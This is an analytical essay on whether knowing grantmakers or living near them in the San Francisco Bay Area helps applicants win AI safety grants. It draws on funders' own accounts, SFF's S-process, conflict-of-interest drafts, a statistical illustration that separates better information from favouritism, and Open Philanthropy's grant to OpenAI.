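# How acquaintance and location affect AI safety grants in the San Francisco Bay Area

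## Who funds AI safety work, where the funders sit, and how a grant is made

AI safety is work to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing severe harm. It includes technical research on how AI systems behave, policy work, and courses and fellowships that bring new people into the field. Philanthropic grants pay for a large share of this work, and a handful of funders make most of them. Some of these funders have staff in San Francisco or Berkeley, California, where many AI safety organisations also work. The person who judges a proposal may therefore work in the same office, attend the same conferences or have the same friends as the person who wrote it. Some researchers elsewhere think they lose funding as a result.

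Funding for AI safety has grown quickly. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career review published in August 2026 by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, puts total donations in 2017 at around $9 million. By its own figures, Coefficient Giving alone gave over $400 million in 2025 and plans to spend over $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient is also the main funder of 80,000 Hours and the former employer of the review's author, so the review is a good source on how grantmakers see their own work but a poor one for criticism of them. Donors from AI companies could increase funding further. Anthropic has gone public, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*.

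### The main funders

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that it supplied well over half of such funding through 2024. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It has separate teams for technical AI safety, AI governance and policy, and "capacity building", which mostly means training and recruiting people.

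The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grants for one donor, Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to build Skype. According to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, twelve outside evaluators recommended $34.33 million in grants in 2025, above the forecast of $10–20 million. Roughly $29 million of that was for AI work. For 2026, SFF estimated $20–40 million, including separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. SFF can support charities in any country the US does not consider an adversary, but it funds companies almost exclusively in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia.

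Small first grants have mostly come from other funders, such as EA Funds. It grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar or hour and that produced many of the field's funders. In August 2026, EA Funds closed its Long-Term Future Fund and opened the Transformative AI Fund in its place. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, grants typically run from $10,000 to $150,000 and rarely exceed $300,000, applications are always open, and a full-time team reads thousands of them. Individuals can apply directly, whereas SFF requires them to first find a fiscal sponsor, a charity that agrees to receive the money on their behalf.

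Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and runs its own funds. It directed over $50 million in 2025 to work on AI, nuclear weapons and a few other risks. Manifund runs a website where people post projects and donors choose which to back. It also gives budgets to regrantors, people who make grants on their own judgement.

Newer and smaller sources of funding keep appearing. The Astralis Foundation, with another funder, Macroscopic Ventures, opened a funding call worth about $10 million in autumn 2026. Lightcone Commons is a platform where donors can follow the recommendations of paid evaluators. Lightcone Infrastructure runs the platform, along with the discussion site LessWrong and the Berkeley event venue Lighthaven, and draws many of the evaluators from its own network.

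### Which funders are in the Bay Area

Of the five main AI safety funders, only Manifund is plainly in the Bay Area, meaning San Francisco, Berkeley, Oakland and the surrounding region, though people often say that AI safety funders in general are there. Coefficient Giving is partly in the Bay Area, Longview is mostly elsewhere, and SFF and the Transformative AI Fund are not based there in any obvious way.

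Coefficient Giving, the most important funder covered here, has main offices in San Francisco and Washington, D.C., coworking space in New York and London, and remote staff in around a dozen countries, according to its May post (Coefficient Giving, 2026). On a typical day twelve people come to the San Francisco office, eleven to Washington and eight to New York. These counts include people who work on global health, housing and operations, so probably well under twelve AI safety grantmakers are in the San Francisco office on a given day. Some of the AI safety staff work in Washington.

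Still, San Francisco matters more to the organisation than the headcount suggests. *Operations Assistants*, a 2025 Open Philanthropy job advert, called the city the organisation's headquarters. Most of the staff fly there a few times a year to spend a week together. Anyone who regularly works from San Francisco or Washington earns 10% more base pay, and new staff who move to either city get help with the cost. One reason Coefficient gives is that sharing a city with many of its grantees makes relationships easier to build, and that useful conversations often happen informally, over lunch or in passing. It says the same of Washington, so a policy researcher there may be as close to Coefficient as an engineer in Berkeley is.

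Manifund runs a San Francisco workspace called Mox and a fellowship in the same city for people who make videos about AI. Longview Philanthropy has offices in London, Washington and New York. In late 2025 it also had at least one person at Constellation, a Berkeley office that AI safety groups share, and intended to grow in the Bay Area. Candidates for its *AI Grantmaker (Generalist or US AI Policy)* role do their work trial in person if they have the right to work in the UK, and others may have to travel to the London office.

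SFF is hard to place on a map. According to its announcement on the listings site Granted AI, jobs at its sister company, Survival and Flourishing Corp, are fully remote. More importantly, the people who judge SFF's applications change with every round, so their locations depend on who is invited. EA Funds describes the staff of the Transformative AI Fund as a full-time team but doesn't name a city for them.

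A minority of the main AI safety funders are based in the Bay Area. The area's share is larger when measured by money, because the dominant funder has its headquarters there, though many of that funder's staff work elsewhere.

In nearly all these cases, nearness is a by-product of where staff work, but the Foresight Institute, a smaller funder, makes it a stated criterion. Its call *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, which closed in October 2026, offered grants, office space and computing power at hubs in San Francisco and Berlin, and gave priority to projects whose members wanted to take part in person.

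### From first contact to payment

Suppose a researcher wants $150,000 to spend a year studying how AI systems mislead their users. How her proposal reaches a funder depends on which of two styles of grantmaking she encounters. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) gives the clearest account of them. Julian Hazell wrote it just after two and a half years on Coefficient's AI governance team.

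In passive grantmaking, the applicant makes the first contact. She answers an open call (an invitation for anyone to apply, also called a request for proposals) or applies unprompted, and a grantmaker evaluates her application. Hazell stresses that the grantmaker can do more than approve or reject it. The grantmaker may ask her to scale up one part of the work and drop another, or may make the second half of the money depend on milestones.

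In active grantmaking, the funder takes the first step. A grantmaker may decide that the field lacks something, write up a project, and pitch it to people who might run it. The grantmaker may also design a new funding programme or persuade an existing grantee to start a new line of work. 80,000 Hours also describes finding people by looking for leads at conferences, and by reading new research and asking its authors what they would do with a million dollars. On Lightcone Commons, evaluators can recommend any organisation in the world, including ones that never applied.

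The difference matters to people far away because an open call at least gives strangers somewhere to apply, while active grantmaking starts from whoever the grantmaker can think of. Hazell reports that Coefficient paused its open call for AI governance work partly to move staff time towards active grantmaking. Funders can also combine the two approaches. Coefficient's *Project Tailwind*, a 2026 call for people to launch ambitious AI safety initiatives, starts from the funder's own view of what is missing and publishes that view for outsiders to see.

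However a proposal arrives, someone has to investigate it. At a funder like Coefficient, the grantmaker asks whether the project would help if it went well and whether the applicant can carry it out. According to 80,000 Hours, AI safety grantmakers seldom answer the first question by calculation, relying instead on rules of thumb, gut feeling, talks with colleagues and the results of similar grants. To answer the second, they vet the applicant for competence and honesty. Because applicants may flatter themselves, the grantmaker also talks to people who have worked closely with them and to neutral experts. The EA Forum post *What's wrong with grantmaking* includes similar questions, such as how strongly former colleagues endorse the applicant. Even a proposal submitted through an open call can therefore depend on who will vouch for the applicant.

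The grantmaker then writes a recommendation, which senior staff approve or reject. If they approve it, the funder settles any conditions and pays. Check-ins follow, from once a year to every other week. Timetables vary. For its $10 million call, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, Astralis Foundation promises a first reply within four weeks and a decision within eight, and says the initial form should take under an hour.

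SFF works differently and has published more about its process than most funders. If our researcher applies there through a fiscal sponsor, her application goes first to Speculators, "trusted individuals" picked by Tallinn or an SFF adviser. She is guaranteed a place in the round only if one of them approves an advance, called a Speculation Grant. SFF says that over 95% of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had received one. This means that SFF evaluates almost nobody without a Speculator's approval. It is not a pass rate, because it doesn't show how many applicants the Speculators turn away.

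The Recommenders, evaluators whom SFF invites for the round, must then at least skim every application that has a Speculation Grant. For each one they enter a marginal utility function, a curve showing how much good each additional dollar would do. Tallinn sets similar curves for how much to defer to each Recommender. Software combines all the curves into proposed grant amounts, which Tallinn can adjust.

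Some recommenders end up with more influence than others. In 2025 three of them sat on a "Freedom Track", for which SFF had forecast $2–4 million, and they accounted for $13.99 million. One research group, Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems, received a recommendation of $1,014,000, and all but $12,000 of it came through those three people. Recommenders talk to one another and revise their numbers, so these were not independent votes, but the figures show how much a grant can depend on a few recommenders.

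Applications for the main 2026 round closed on 22 April, and Speculators had until 6 May. SFF planned to announce its recommendations in September and pay by the end of the year. A Speculation Grant usually arrives within a month of approval.

Hazell guesses that 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. He calls this a low-confidence estimate that took him 20 minutes, and says the total might reach 70 to 90 with programme leaders and advisers included. He also expects these people to direct more than $1 billion in 2026. If both guesses hold, each grantmaker is responsible for roughly $17 million to $33 million a year. Even if the staff estimate is well off, grantmakers are short of time. Hazell regularly saw plausible proposals rejected or left waiting because nobody had time to evaluate them. This gives grantmakers a reason to favour applicants whom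 a trusted colleague can quickly vouch for.

### How closeness could affect a decision

Closeness could affect a grant through personal acquaintance, referral or attendance. The grantmaker may already know the applicant as a friend, former colleague or familiar face. Someone the grantmaker trusts may recommend an applicant the grantmaker may not have met. Or the applicant may attend a conference or work in a shared office and have a conversation there that would not have started by email. *Fundraising for Mox coworking and events in SF*, an appeal for Manifund's workspace, gives the workspace's purpose as bringing AI safety people together with San Francisco's tech scene and AI labs.

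Distance makes it harder to attend events than to get a referral. Someone in Berkeley can take a train to an evening event in the Bay Area, while someone in Bangalore needs a flight and perhaps a visa. A referral can be made by email. A well-connected researcher in London may therefore have a better chance of a grant than a newcomer in Oakland with no contacts, so evidence that connections help does not by itself show that being in the Bay Area helps.

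The central question, then, is this: of two equally good applicants, is the one near the funders more likely to get the money?

Comparing equally good applicants is hard because of confounding. A confounder is a third factor that causes two things and so makes one look like the cause of the other. For example, a grantmaker who never looks at addresses might receive 100 applications from the Bay Area and 100 from elsewhere. She funds 40% of experienced researchers and 10% of beginners. Experienced people tend to move to Berkeley for jobs, so 60 of the local applicants are experienced, compared with 20 of the others. She therefore funds 28 local applicants and 16 from elsewhere, and the whole gap is due to experience.

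Comparing only people with the same experience would fix that example, but it can hide a real benefit of closeness if some local applicants got their experience through a job that a grantmaker's friend told them about. With active grantmaking, the comparison also misses researchers whom no one thought to approach, because they never appear among the rejected.

Each type of available evidence has limits. Testimony from funders and applicants helps explain how decisions are made and what people believe about them, but it cannot show how often something happens, and those who speak up are rarely typical. Documents such as conflict-of-interest disclosures can show that a tie existed, but not necessarily whether it changed the decision. Grant records, such as SFF's published lists or Manifund's *Trace*, a database of AI safety grants from public sources, give names and amounts, but they leave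 out rejected applicants, so they cannot be used to calculate a success rate. Addresses can also be misleading. For example, SFF's 2025 grant of $719,000 for the Oxford China Policy Lab went to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative as the receiving charity.

Natural experiments come closest to showing whether being near a funder helps applicants win grants. In these, an outside event changes how near applicants are to a funder but not how good they are. For example, a funder might open an office in a new city for reasons unrelated to the applicants there. If those applicants then start to win more grants than similar people in other cities, nearness is the likely cause.

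## What funders say about knowing applicants and trusting referrals

In April 2019, EA Forum readers asked the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, the forerunner of the Transformative AI Fund, whom they had turned down and why, and one manager answered at length. Five volunteers with other jobs ran the fund at the time. They took applications for about a month, then reopened for two more weeks after an unexpected donation of about $715,000, and received almost 100 applications in all. *Long-Term Future Fund* (Habryka, Toner, Wage and colleagues, 2019) lists 23 recommended grants worth $923,150, and *April 2019* (EA Funds, 2019) lists a final payout of $875,150 to 21 grantees.

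### The exchange of April 2019

The manager who answered was Oliver Habryka, who worked on LessWrong and had written up most of the grants. The first reason he listed for refusing applications was that some plans seemed good but came from strangers he didn't have time to assess. He said this was probably why the grants leaned towards people the team had dealt with before. Several of his other reasons had nothing to do with acquaintance. Some applicants had asked for less than the $10,000 minimum, some had plans that were far too ambitious for their resources, and some had plans he couldn't understand.

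One reader called this understandable but very unfortunate, and wanted a fund where living near or otherwise knowing a grantmaker was not a key part of getting a grant.

Habryka replied that the fund did not depend on knowing people in person. He had never interacted directly with about 6 of the 14 grantees he had written up. He said it mattered more that someone the grantmakers trusted could speak for the applicant, or that the applicant had shown good judgement in public, such as in discussions on the EA Forum or LessWrong. One applicant was recommended by Tyler Cowen, an economist who runs a grant programme called Emergent Ventures. Habryka had dealt with Cowen only once, in an email chain around 2015, but the endorsement helped because he thought well of Cowen's writing and grantmaking. He gave it less weight than he might have because he did not know how freely Cowen gave referrals.

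Habryka had dealt directly with the other 8 or so of the 14, but without the same count for the people he rejected, we can't tell whether contact raised an applicant's chances. He also said that someone on the team had a second-degree connection to the large majority of applications, which may matter more. If he meant all the applications and not only the successful ones, people without connections had mostly not applied, so most of the sorting by acquaintance happened before the fund read anything.

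The published reasons for each grant partly support Habryka's account. He recommended $28,000 for Mikhail Yagudin, who wanted to give copies of a Harry Potter fan novel about scientific thinking to mathematics olympiad medallists. Habryka did not know Yagudin and had no strong endorsement of him, which he called the weakest part of the case. He was reassured that two experienced teams were working with Yagudin. In recommending a grant to Alex Turner, a doctoral student, he cited the textbook reviews and research ideas that Turner had posted on LessWrong. But he doubted Turner's line of research, so he also wanted the opinion of researchers he trusted, and thought he would not have recommended the grant without it.

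Other members relied more on people they knew. Matt Wage wrote that several people the fund trusted had recommended Shahar Avin, and that a trusted academic thought well of Lucius Caviola. Alex Zhu recommended three independent researchers and wrote of each that he learned a lot about AI safety every time they talked. An outsider with an equally promising agenda could not have received that endorsement without first talking with Zhu.

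Habryka said he was the only fund manager living in the Bay Area, at least full time, correcting a commenter who believed that at least three of the four named managers lived there. Matt Fallshaw was in Australia, Helen Toner was probably at Georgetown in Washington, Zhu had no fixed home, and Wage turned out to live in Hong Kong, though Habryka first said New York. The fund had deliberately picked members whose networks did not overlap. Habryka was only one of five members, but he wrote up well over half of the grants, so his contacts probably had more than a fifth of the influence.

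### Parties, shared work and an application from Alaska

The same commenter theorised that living near grantmakers would help applicants because evaluating applications is tiring, while talking to people at parties is fun. A grantmaker who meets people socially learns about them with little effort and can use that knowledge when they apply. The commenter thought this would push people to waste money living in expensive cities, and proposed putting grantmakers in different places, ideally cheap ones, and letting applicants move to where the funding was. The commenter had met more people in effective altruism during six months at the EA Hotel, a subsidised residence in the English seaside town of Blackpool, than in the previous six months in the Bay Area.

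Habryka did not think this described him. He found parties exhausting and rarely went. He learned about people by working with them, and he thought this gave far better evidence than an interview, in which the applicant tries to look good and the interviewer tries to see through it. He compared it to hiring, where a test of the actual work predicts performance better than an interview.

Habryka is probably right that watching someone solve a problem for a few hours tells you more than a chat over drinks. But the dispute over parties matters less to people far away, because shared work also depends on place. Habryka's examples of where he had worked with people included the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on reasoning, and the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. A researcher in Nairobi was as unlikely to have worked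 with their staff as to have attended their parties. The online forums were the exception, and Habryka gave them real weight.

Habryka did count location against one applicant, ALLFED, which works on feeding people after global catastrophes. Its proposal was not about AI safety, but the same people judged it by the same process. Habryka and colleagues left the reasons for refusals out of the main text, but he gave his in a comment after ALLFED asked. He thought the cause was less important than others he funded and had heard of bad experiences with the team. He also considered partly remote work a major drawback for a research team, and thought a base in Alaska would make it hard to attract talent and talk to other researchers. He said one person had left over the location.

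The applicant answered that ALLFED had a strong team in London and Oxford, that being spread out had brought in more varied people and contacts, and that people with the right talents should be able to contribute wherever they lived. Habryka's objection was about distance from other researchers, not from the funder. The effect on an applicant in a remote place is the same, but a grantmaker with no local friends could honestly hold this view, and the objection would remain if the fund hired managers in more cities.

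### How long it takes to vet a stranger

Another reader thought the fund should not appoint managers who were too busy to vet people they didn't know. If it had to appoint such managers, this reader suggested, it could judge proposals on the plan alone, without knowing who the applicants were.

Habryka estimated that when a plan takes real skill, which he thought nearly all did, vetting someone known only from an application form takes at least 5 extra hours, and often 10, of interviews, references and analysis. He expected the average grant to do net harm if the fund skipped this work. After excluding the half of the applications that a quick reading would rule out, he estimated that the vetting would take about two people working full time for the month. The reader thought this was a reasonable amount of work for giving away nearly $1 million. Habryka replied that very few people had a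 record of good judgement in this field, and that those who did had other full-time jobs they would not leave.

Finding people was therefore a bigger obstacle than money. Another commenter used Habryka's estimate of the fund's running costs to value staff time at about $85 an hour. At that rate, ten hours of vetting would cost $850, less than a tenth of the smallest grant. A further suggestion was to spend about 5% of the fund's money on support staff, which would have been about $46,000 in that round. Habryka was open to hiring someone part time but wondered who would manage them.

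A modern approach similar to blind judging separates the project from the person. In an ordinary application, one person identifies a gap in the field, designs a project to fill it and proposes to run it, and the grantmaker must judge all of this at once. References mostly help with judging whether that person can run the project. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, runs a call named the Launch Sequence that accepts proposals from people who do not expect to lead the work. It pays $10,000 for each proposal it publishes and $1,000 for a published idea, then helps to find funders and a leader. A stranger can therefore get a good idea published without anyone vouching for them, but the choice of leader still depends on whom the people searching have heard of.

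The shortage of time got worse as the Long-Term Future Fund grew. It received 211 applications in 2020 and funded 34, for about $1.3 million. Between March 2022 and March 2023 it received 878 and funded 263, for about $9.1 million. Its managers generally worked on it for 3 to 10 hours a week. Vetting all 878 at Habryka's minimum of five hours each would have taken about 4,400 hours, more than eight managers could work in a year at ten hours a week. By then one manager usually judged each application and a second person checked the decision, so an applicant's chances may have depended more on whom that manager knew or could ask.

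The success rate rose from 16% to 30% even as applications increased, but the counts do not separate strangers from acquaintances. One former manager left because of other duties and then decided not to return, partly out of scepticism about money that moved mainly within existing social circles with little supervision. They also thought the fund had recruited its managers from too narrow a pool, and that people with more time and less expertise could do the job well.

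### An evaluator's account of the Survival and Flourishing Fund

In 2021 SFF had too much money rather than too little, but its evaluators were still short of time. Six recommenders, including Habryka, distributed $9.6 million in one round. Deciding alone, each would have returned a good part of it for lack of worthwhile places to put it. Another of the six, who was not an effective altruist and disagreed deeply with much of the movement, published a long account of the round. This recommender had only praise for how seriously the others took the job, and that mix of disagreement and praise makes the account more useful than a purely critical or promotional one.

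SFF's system, called the S-process, already used curves showing the value of each extra dollar given to an applicant. A recommender set each curve with three numbers: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how sharply the value fell in between. The software then took the recommenders in turn, each time assigning $1,000 to the applicant that the recommender's curves valued most, until the money ran out.

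An applicant therefore needed only one enthusiastic recommender, and indifference from the other five did little harm. This helps an unusual project that one recommender happens to understand, but not a project that none of the six has time to look into. The Long-Term Future Fund had tried something similar in 2019, when it let each member direct 15% of the budget, about $138,000 in that round, largely on their own judgement unless a colleague objected.

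The recommender listed ten things that would raise an applicant's chances, but stressed that these were not what anyone should want from applicants. One was to associate with insiders without getting close enough to create a conflict of interest.

Insiders knew that SFF existed and how to apply well, and the details of the S-process made this knowledge worth money. If an organisation needs $200,000 and asks for exactly that, and the value of each additional dollar falls in a straight line to zero, the S-process will tend to stop short of the full sum. If the organisation can make a credible case for spending $400,000, the 200,000th dollar is still worth half as much as the first, and it will probably get its $200,000 or more. Anyone with a friend who had been through a round could learn this from them. The recommender published it partly so that outsiders could know it too.

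Insiders also took the recommenders less time to evaluate. If one of the six knew an applicant, or knew someone who did, that counted for a lot, because nobody had the hours to investigate from scratch. The recommenders relied heavily on existing impressions, and some six- or seven-figure grants went out after remarkably little investigation.

People were also more comfortable with groups that had a credible EA label, and gave them the benefit of the doubt because they assumed these groups would behave predictably and avoid embarrassing anyone. More than half of the money went to organisations with explicit EA branding in their application titles, though SFF has no formal link to the movement. Some of that must be due to who chose to apply, but the account doesn't show how much.

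Two of the recommender's own decisions show how this worked. The recommender at first thought that Ought, a nonprofit that built AI tools to help with research, might be harmful. Much of the others' support for it seemed to rest on knowing the people involved, whom the recommender did not know. Since others disagreed and the project had possible benefits, the recommender decided that it was probably good on balance and stopped opposing a grant. In the second case, the recommender gave nothing to a proposal to fund scientific research in a new way, possibly because of other people's impressions, and later worried about having relied on them too much.

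The recommender's remedy was to hire people to investigate every applicant before the evaluators started, and to look more closely at those in line for large sums. Habryka had considered a similar approach two years earlier.

### Why funders want to hear from other funders

Contacts may improve a funder's choices as well as save time. Linchuan Zhang (2023), drawing on experience as a grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund, argues in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* that a funder without contacts will do worse than chance, however many hours it spends on the application itself. If a fairly well-known project in effective altruism is still looking for money, there is a good chance that other grantmakers have already rejected it, sometimes for reasons they cannot publish.

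In an invented example, a well-informed funder chooses first from 100 proposals, half of them good, and backs 40 good ones and 10 bad ones. That leaves 10 good and 40 bad, so a newcomer who can't tell them apart has a 20% chance of picking a good one, compared with 50% in the original pile. Economists call it adverse selection when the choices of better-informed people leave the less informed with worse options.

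Zhang's anonymised cases show what an informed funder may know about an applicant. One academic claimed to have a new line of research, but Zhang asked around and found a respected scientist in a nearby field who said it was a common one. Another applicant looked fine until a fellow manager mentioned rumours, and Zhang's own enquiries turned up serious doubts about the person's integrity. Zhang had in mind evidence such as plagiarism and faked data. Several donors had backed projects because they were sure the fund would do so and they could move faster. When a manager checked, the fund had already rejected some of these projects.

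The fund seldom publishes its reasons for refusing people. Zhang's explanations include confidentiality, the time it takes to write up refusals, the unkindness of criticising small applicants in public, and the worry that other funders would copy a subjective judgement. These are decent reasons, but together they mean that a funder can get this information only by talking privately with other funders. Stein-Perlman (2026), in *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, gives new grantmakers the same warning and likewise advises them to ask people who might know something. Stein-Perlman also tells them to seek out projects, adding that most great ideas come from one's network. Many of these points, as Stein-Perlman says, rest on reasoning rather than experience, but they fairly represent the advice that new grantmakers now get.

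The argument justifies calling other grantmakers about an applicant, but not preferring applicants one knows. It also assumes that the informed funder's refusals are mostly right. Zhang gives a case where they may not be. Some warning signs in an applicant's record worried Zhang, but another grantmaker funded the applicant before Zhang had finished checking, and as far as Zhang could later tell, none of the worries came true. Zhang also acknowledges that funders who coordinate closely are more likely to make the same mistakes. This could be serious for an applicant far away, because one hasty refusal may influence other funders, and the applicant will not know there is a refusal to answer.

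Someone replying on behalf of Manifund took a different view, asking whether this kind of funding is more like choosing a university class, where every bad admission hurts, or like investing in very young companies, where one huge success makes up for 99 failures. Suppose that out of 100 projects, one does 1,000 units of good, four do 100 units of harm each and the rest do nothing. Funding all of them yields a net gain of 600 units, and screening that rejects the one great project loses all the good. If instead two projects each do 1,000 units of good and three each do 1,000 units of harm, funding everything yields a net loss of 1,000 units, and screening is essential. The Manifund writer thought the first case more realistic. Another commenter pointed out that an investor can lose no more than the money invested, while a bad grant in this field can do damage well beyond the money. How much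 funders need their networks depends on how the harm from bad grants compares with the good from the best ones, and nobody in the exchange had data on that.

### Better information or a lower bar for friends

*Some ways I think about evaluating grant applications*, by an evaluator for SFF and the blogger Scott Alexander's ACX Grants programme, supports giving "bonus points" to applicants whom the evaluator already knows and thinks well of. The evaluator considers wanting to fund one's friends a bias, but thinks that knowing someone is trustworthy is strong evidence and that ignoring it would be just as wrong. The evaluator also likes to give outsiders their first funding, and finds that easier when they can show results.

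The distinction is real, and a made-up example shows what follows from it. Suppose a funder has 100 applicants it knows and 100 strangers. Quality follows the same bell curve in both groups, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so about 16 people in each group have a quality above 1. The funder can't see quality, so it forms an impression of each applicant. The reliability of that impression, *r*, is the share of the variance in impressions that comes from real differences in quality. A sensible funder discounts unreliable impressions by estimating an applicant's quality as *r* times the impression. Across a group, these estimates have a standard deviation of √*r*. The funder backs everyone with an estimated quality of at least 1, whether or not it knows them.

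If *r* is 0.8 for applicants the funder knows, its estimates of them have a standard deviation of 0.89. The bar is then 1.12 standard deviations above the mean, and about 13% get funded. If *r* is 0.3 for strangers, the estimates are closer to the average, with a standard deviation of 0.55. The same bar is then 1.83 standard deviations above the mean, and about 3% get funded. Known applicants are about four times as likely to be funded, even though the funder shows no favouritism and the two groups are equal in quality.

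Favouritism, by contrast, means accepting a lower estimated quality from friends. A funder that knows no more about its friends than about strangers, with *r* at 0.3 for both, but lowers the bar for friends to 0.61 will also fund 13% of its friends and 3% of strangers. We therefore can't tell the two funders apart by their success rates, but we could by looking at the grants themselves.

| Illustrative funder | Funded: known / strangers | Weakest funded: known / strangers | Average funded: known / strangers |
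|---|---|---|---|
| Knows more about acquaintances, same bar for all | 13% / 3% | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.45 / 1.22 |
| Knows equally little about both, lower bar for friends | 13% / 3% | 0.61 / 1.00 | 0.89 / 1.22 |
| Knows more about acquaintances and lowers their bar to 0.80 | 19% / 3% | 0.80 / 1.00 | 1.29 / 1.22 |

The figures for quality are the funder's own estimates, which in this model are right on average. If the funder treats acquaintances differently only because it has better information about them, its weakest grants to them should turn out about as well as its weakest grants to strangers. If it holds acquaintances to a lower bar, its weakest grants to them should turn out worse. A good average record among people in a funder's network doesn't rule out favouritism. The funder in the last row favours its friends, but its grants to them still look better on average than its grants to strangers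 because it is so good at spotting the best of them.

The fair funder in the first row also turns down most of the good strangers. About 16 of the 100 strangers have a quality above 1, but it funds only 3 people, and the rest lose out because nobody could vouch for them. If a funder knows more people in Berkeley than in Bangalore, more of the Berkeley applicants will count as known, and location will matter even if nobody looks at an address. More hours of vetting would help these strangers, whereas favouritism calls for rules about who may judge whom.

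Most of what the grantmakers say fits the first row. Habryka's complaint that he could not assess strangers is about reliability. His admission that the grants leaned towards known people is credible, since it made the fund look worse and invited the criticism that followed. Denials of bias are less credible, even when sincere, because a grantmaker who has come to like someone over years of shared work will feel sure of that person's ability, and this feels just like having good information. Neither Habryka nor the SFF recommender could have told by introspection whether some of their confidence came from liking the applicant.

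Evaluators' preferences matter as well as the information they have. The evaluator who defends bonus points also favours funding shared offices and events that serve the donor's own community, arguing that nobody outside will pay for them and that it is good to support things that you and the people around you enjoy. For a donor in Berkeley, that is an openly stated reason to fund things in Berkeley, and better vetting of strangers would not change it.

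The grantmakers who have explained their decisions publicly are also an unrepresentative sample. Three of SFF's six recommenders in 2021 chose to stay anonymous. Habryka answered critics in a thread of more than 180 comments, and one participant warned that some of the comments would make future grantmakers less willing to explain themselves in public. Habryka's fund later stopped requiring detailed write-ups because its managers were too busy with applications, so its published reasoning is least detailed for the years when it gave the most money. Grantmakers who never discuss their decisions could be fairer or much less fair than these few.

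Distinguishing between the rows of the table would require the scores that grantmakers gave at the time and a later assessment of each project by judges who did not know which grantees were friends of the fund. The scores have existed since the 2019 round. Habryka and colleagues told a reader who asked about the process that, in that round, each member entered a score from −5 to +5 for each application in a shared spreadsheet and abstained where they had a conflict of interest.

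## Conflict-of-interest rules and the ties they disclose

In 2019 the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund had no firm list of ties that should make a colleague abstain, and decided case by case. In 2020 Habryka drafted a list with the other managers and staff of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and posted it on the EA Forum for criticism. He had to decide how well a grantmaker could know an applicant before it became a problem.

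### The Long-Term Future Fund's draft policy

In the draft *LTFF Conflict of Interest Policy* (Habryka, 2020), the Long-Term Future Fund expected to make "a significant fraction" of its grants to people and organisations its managers had a past relationship with, which Habryka attributed to the nature of the field. The draft therefore let few ties block a grant or require a manager to withdraw from the decision. To compensate, the fund would publish the ties of managers who took part.

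| Tie between manager and applicant | What the draft required |
|---|---|
| Close family; a romantic or sexual partner, now or within the past year | Recusal |
| Housemate; earlier partner, if the relationship was substantial; someone who shares a partner with the manager; employer or funder of the manager's partner or very close friend | Publication if the manager took part and the fund made the grant |
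| Close friend, at roughly four hours a month together; partner in a project with at least $10,000 at stake or over 50 hours of work; someone the manager is assessing for another job or grant | Disclosure, but no recusal |
| Ordinary friend | Nothing |

A separate draft policy from the Centre for Effective Altruism barred managers from proposing or voting for grants to their own organisations, including any that had employed them in the past year.

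Managers with the closest ties to an applicant had no vote, but their recusals generally stayed private, so the public was least likely to hear about those ties. A manager could also judge a friend's application without telling anyone. The draft encouraged managers to mention other things that might sway them, such as a shared week-long retreat, a large favour or an unusual reluctance to say no, but left this to their judgement.

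### Who should decide when a manager knows the applicant

The first commenter thought the draft was too lax and wanted recusal for close friends and active collaborators. Another pointed out that if there were several managers in different places, one could deal with the applicant while another decided. A third wanted managers with no ties to the applicant to research such applications themselves, which would reduce an unfair bias towards people already "in the community".

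Habryka replied that usually only one or two managers knew enough about a project to judge it, and they were also the most likely to have a tie. The team could spend at most about an hour together on each grant. If the informed manager stepped out, the others would have to take that person's word or pass up some of the best grants. If they took that person's word, the decision would look independent, but the votes would only reflect trust in a colleague. He preferred to let managers with weaker ties vote, while disclosing the tie and collecting more outside references.

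One critic replied that the policy achieves nothing if the conflicted manager still in effect decides. Others suggested that a recused manager could still supply information. Habryka had found that recused people stop arguing for a grant, and the grant then becomes much less likely. He worried that this would penalize projects and grantmakers for getting to know each other.

The volunteers did not have time for independent checks, and Habryka doubted that colleagues without the right background could judge some projects at all. As with vetting strangers, money was not the obstacle.

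He worried that the fund would lose good grants if the only informed manager had to recuse themselves. By the same reasoning, the fund also loses good grants when no manager is informed in the first place, as is usually the case for applicants without connections. The draft relaxed the rules to prevent the first kind of loss but did nothing to prevent the second.

Another commenter wanted managers who were more isolated, socially and geographically, from "the Bay Area scene". Habryka replied that the team was already spread out, but he also expected that if friendship forced recusal, the fund would very often have just one member left to vote. His forecast suggests that a team spread over several continents can still be friends with most of its applicants, so moving grantmakers out of Berkeley would not by itself remove those ties.

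The published ties would also have covered only successful applicants. The fund did not name rejected applicants, and Habryka was not planning conflict statements for them, though he regretted the loss of accountability. The public record would not show whether an old quarrel had led a manager to vote against someone.

### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

Habryka defended his reluctance to use recusal partly by saying he believed Open Philanthropy had a laxer policy. Open Philanthropy's best-known conflict-of-interest case is its grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory. Critics on the EA Forum were still citing the grant in 2023. Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $30 million over three years. In return, its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee the laboratory's safety and governance work with one other board member.

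According to the grant page, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Habryka's later draft would have required managers to disclose publicly that they shared a house with an applicant, and to recuse themselves if the applicant was close family. It did not settle how to treat a fiancée's brother who was one of many employees at the applicant organisation.

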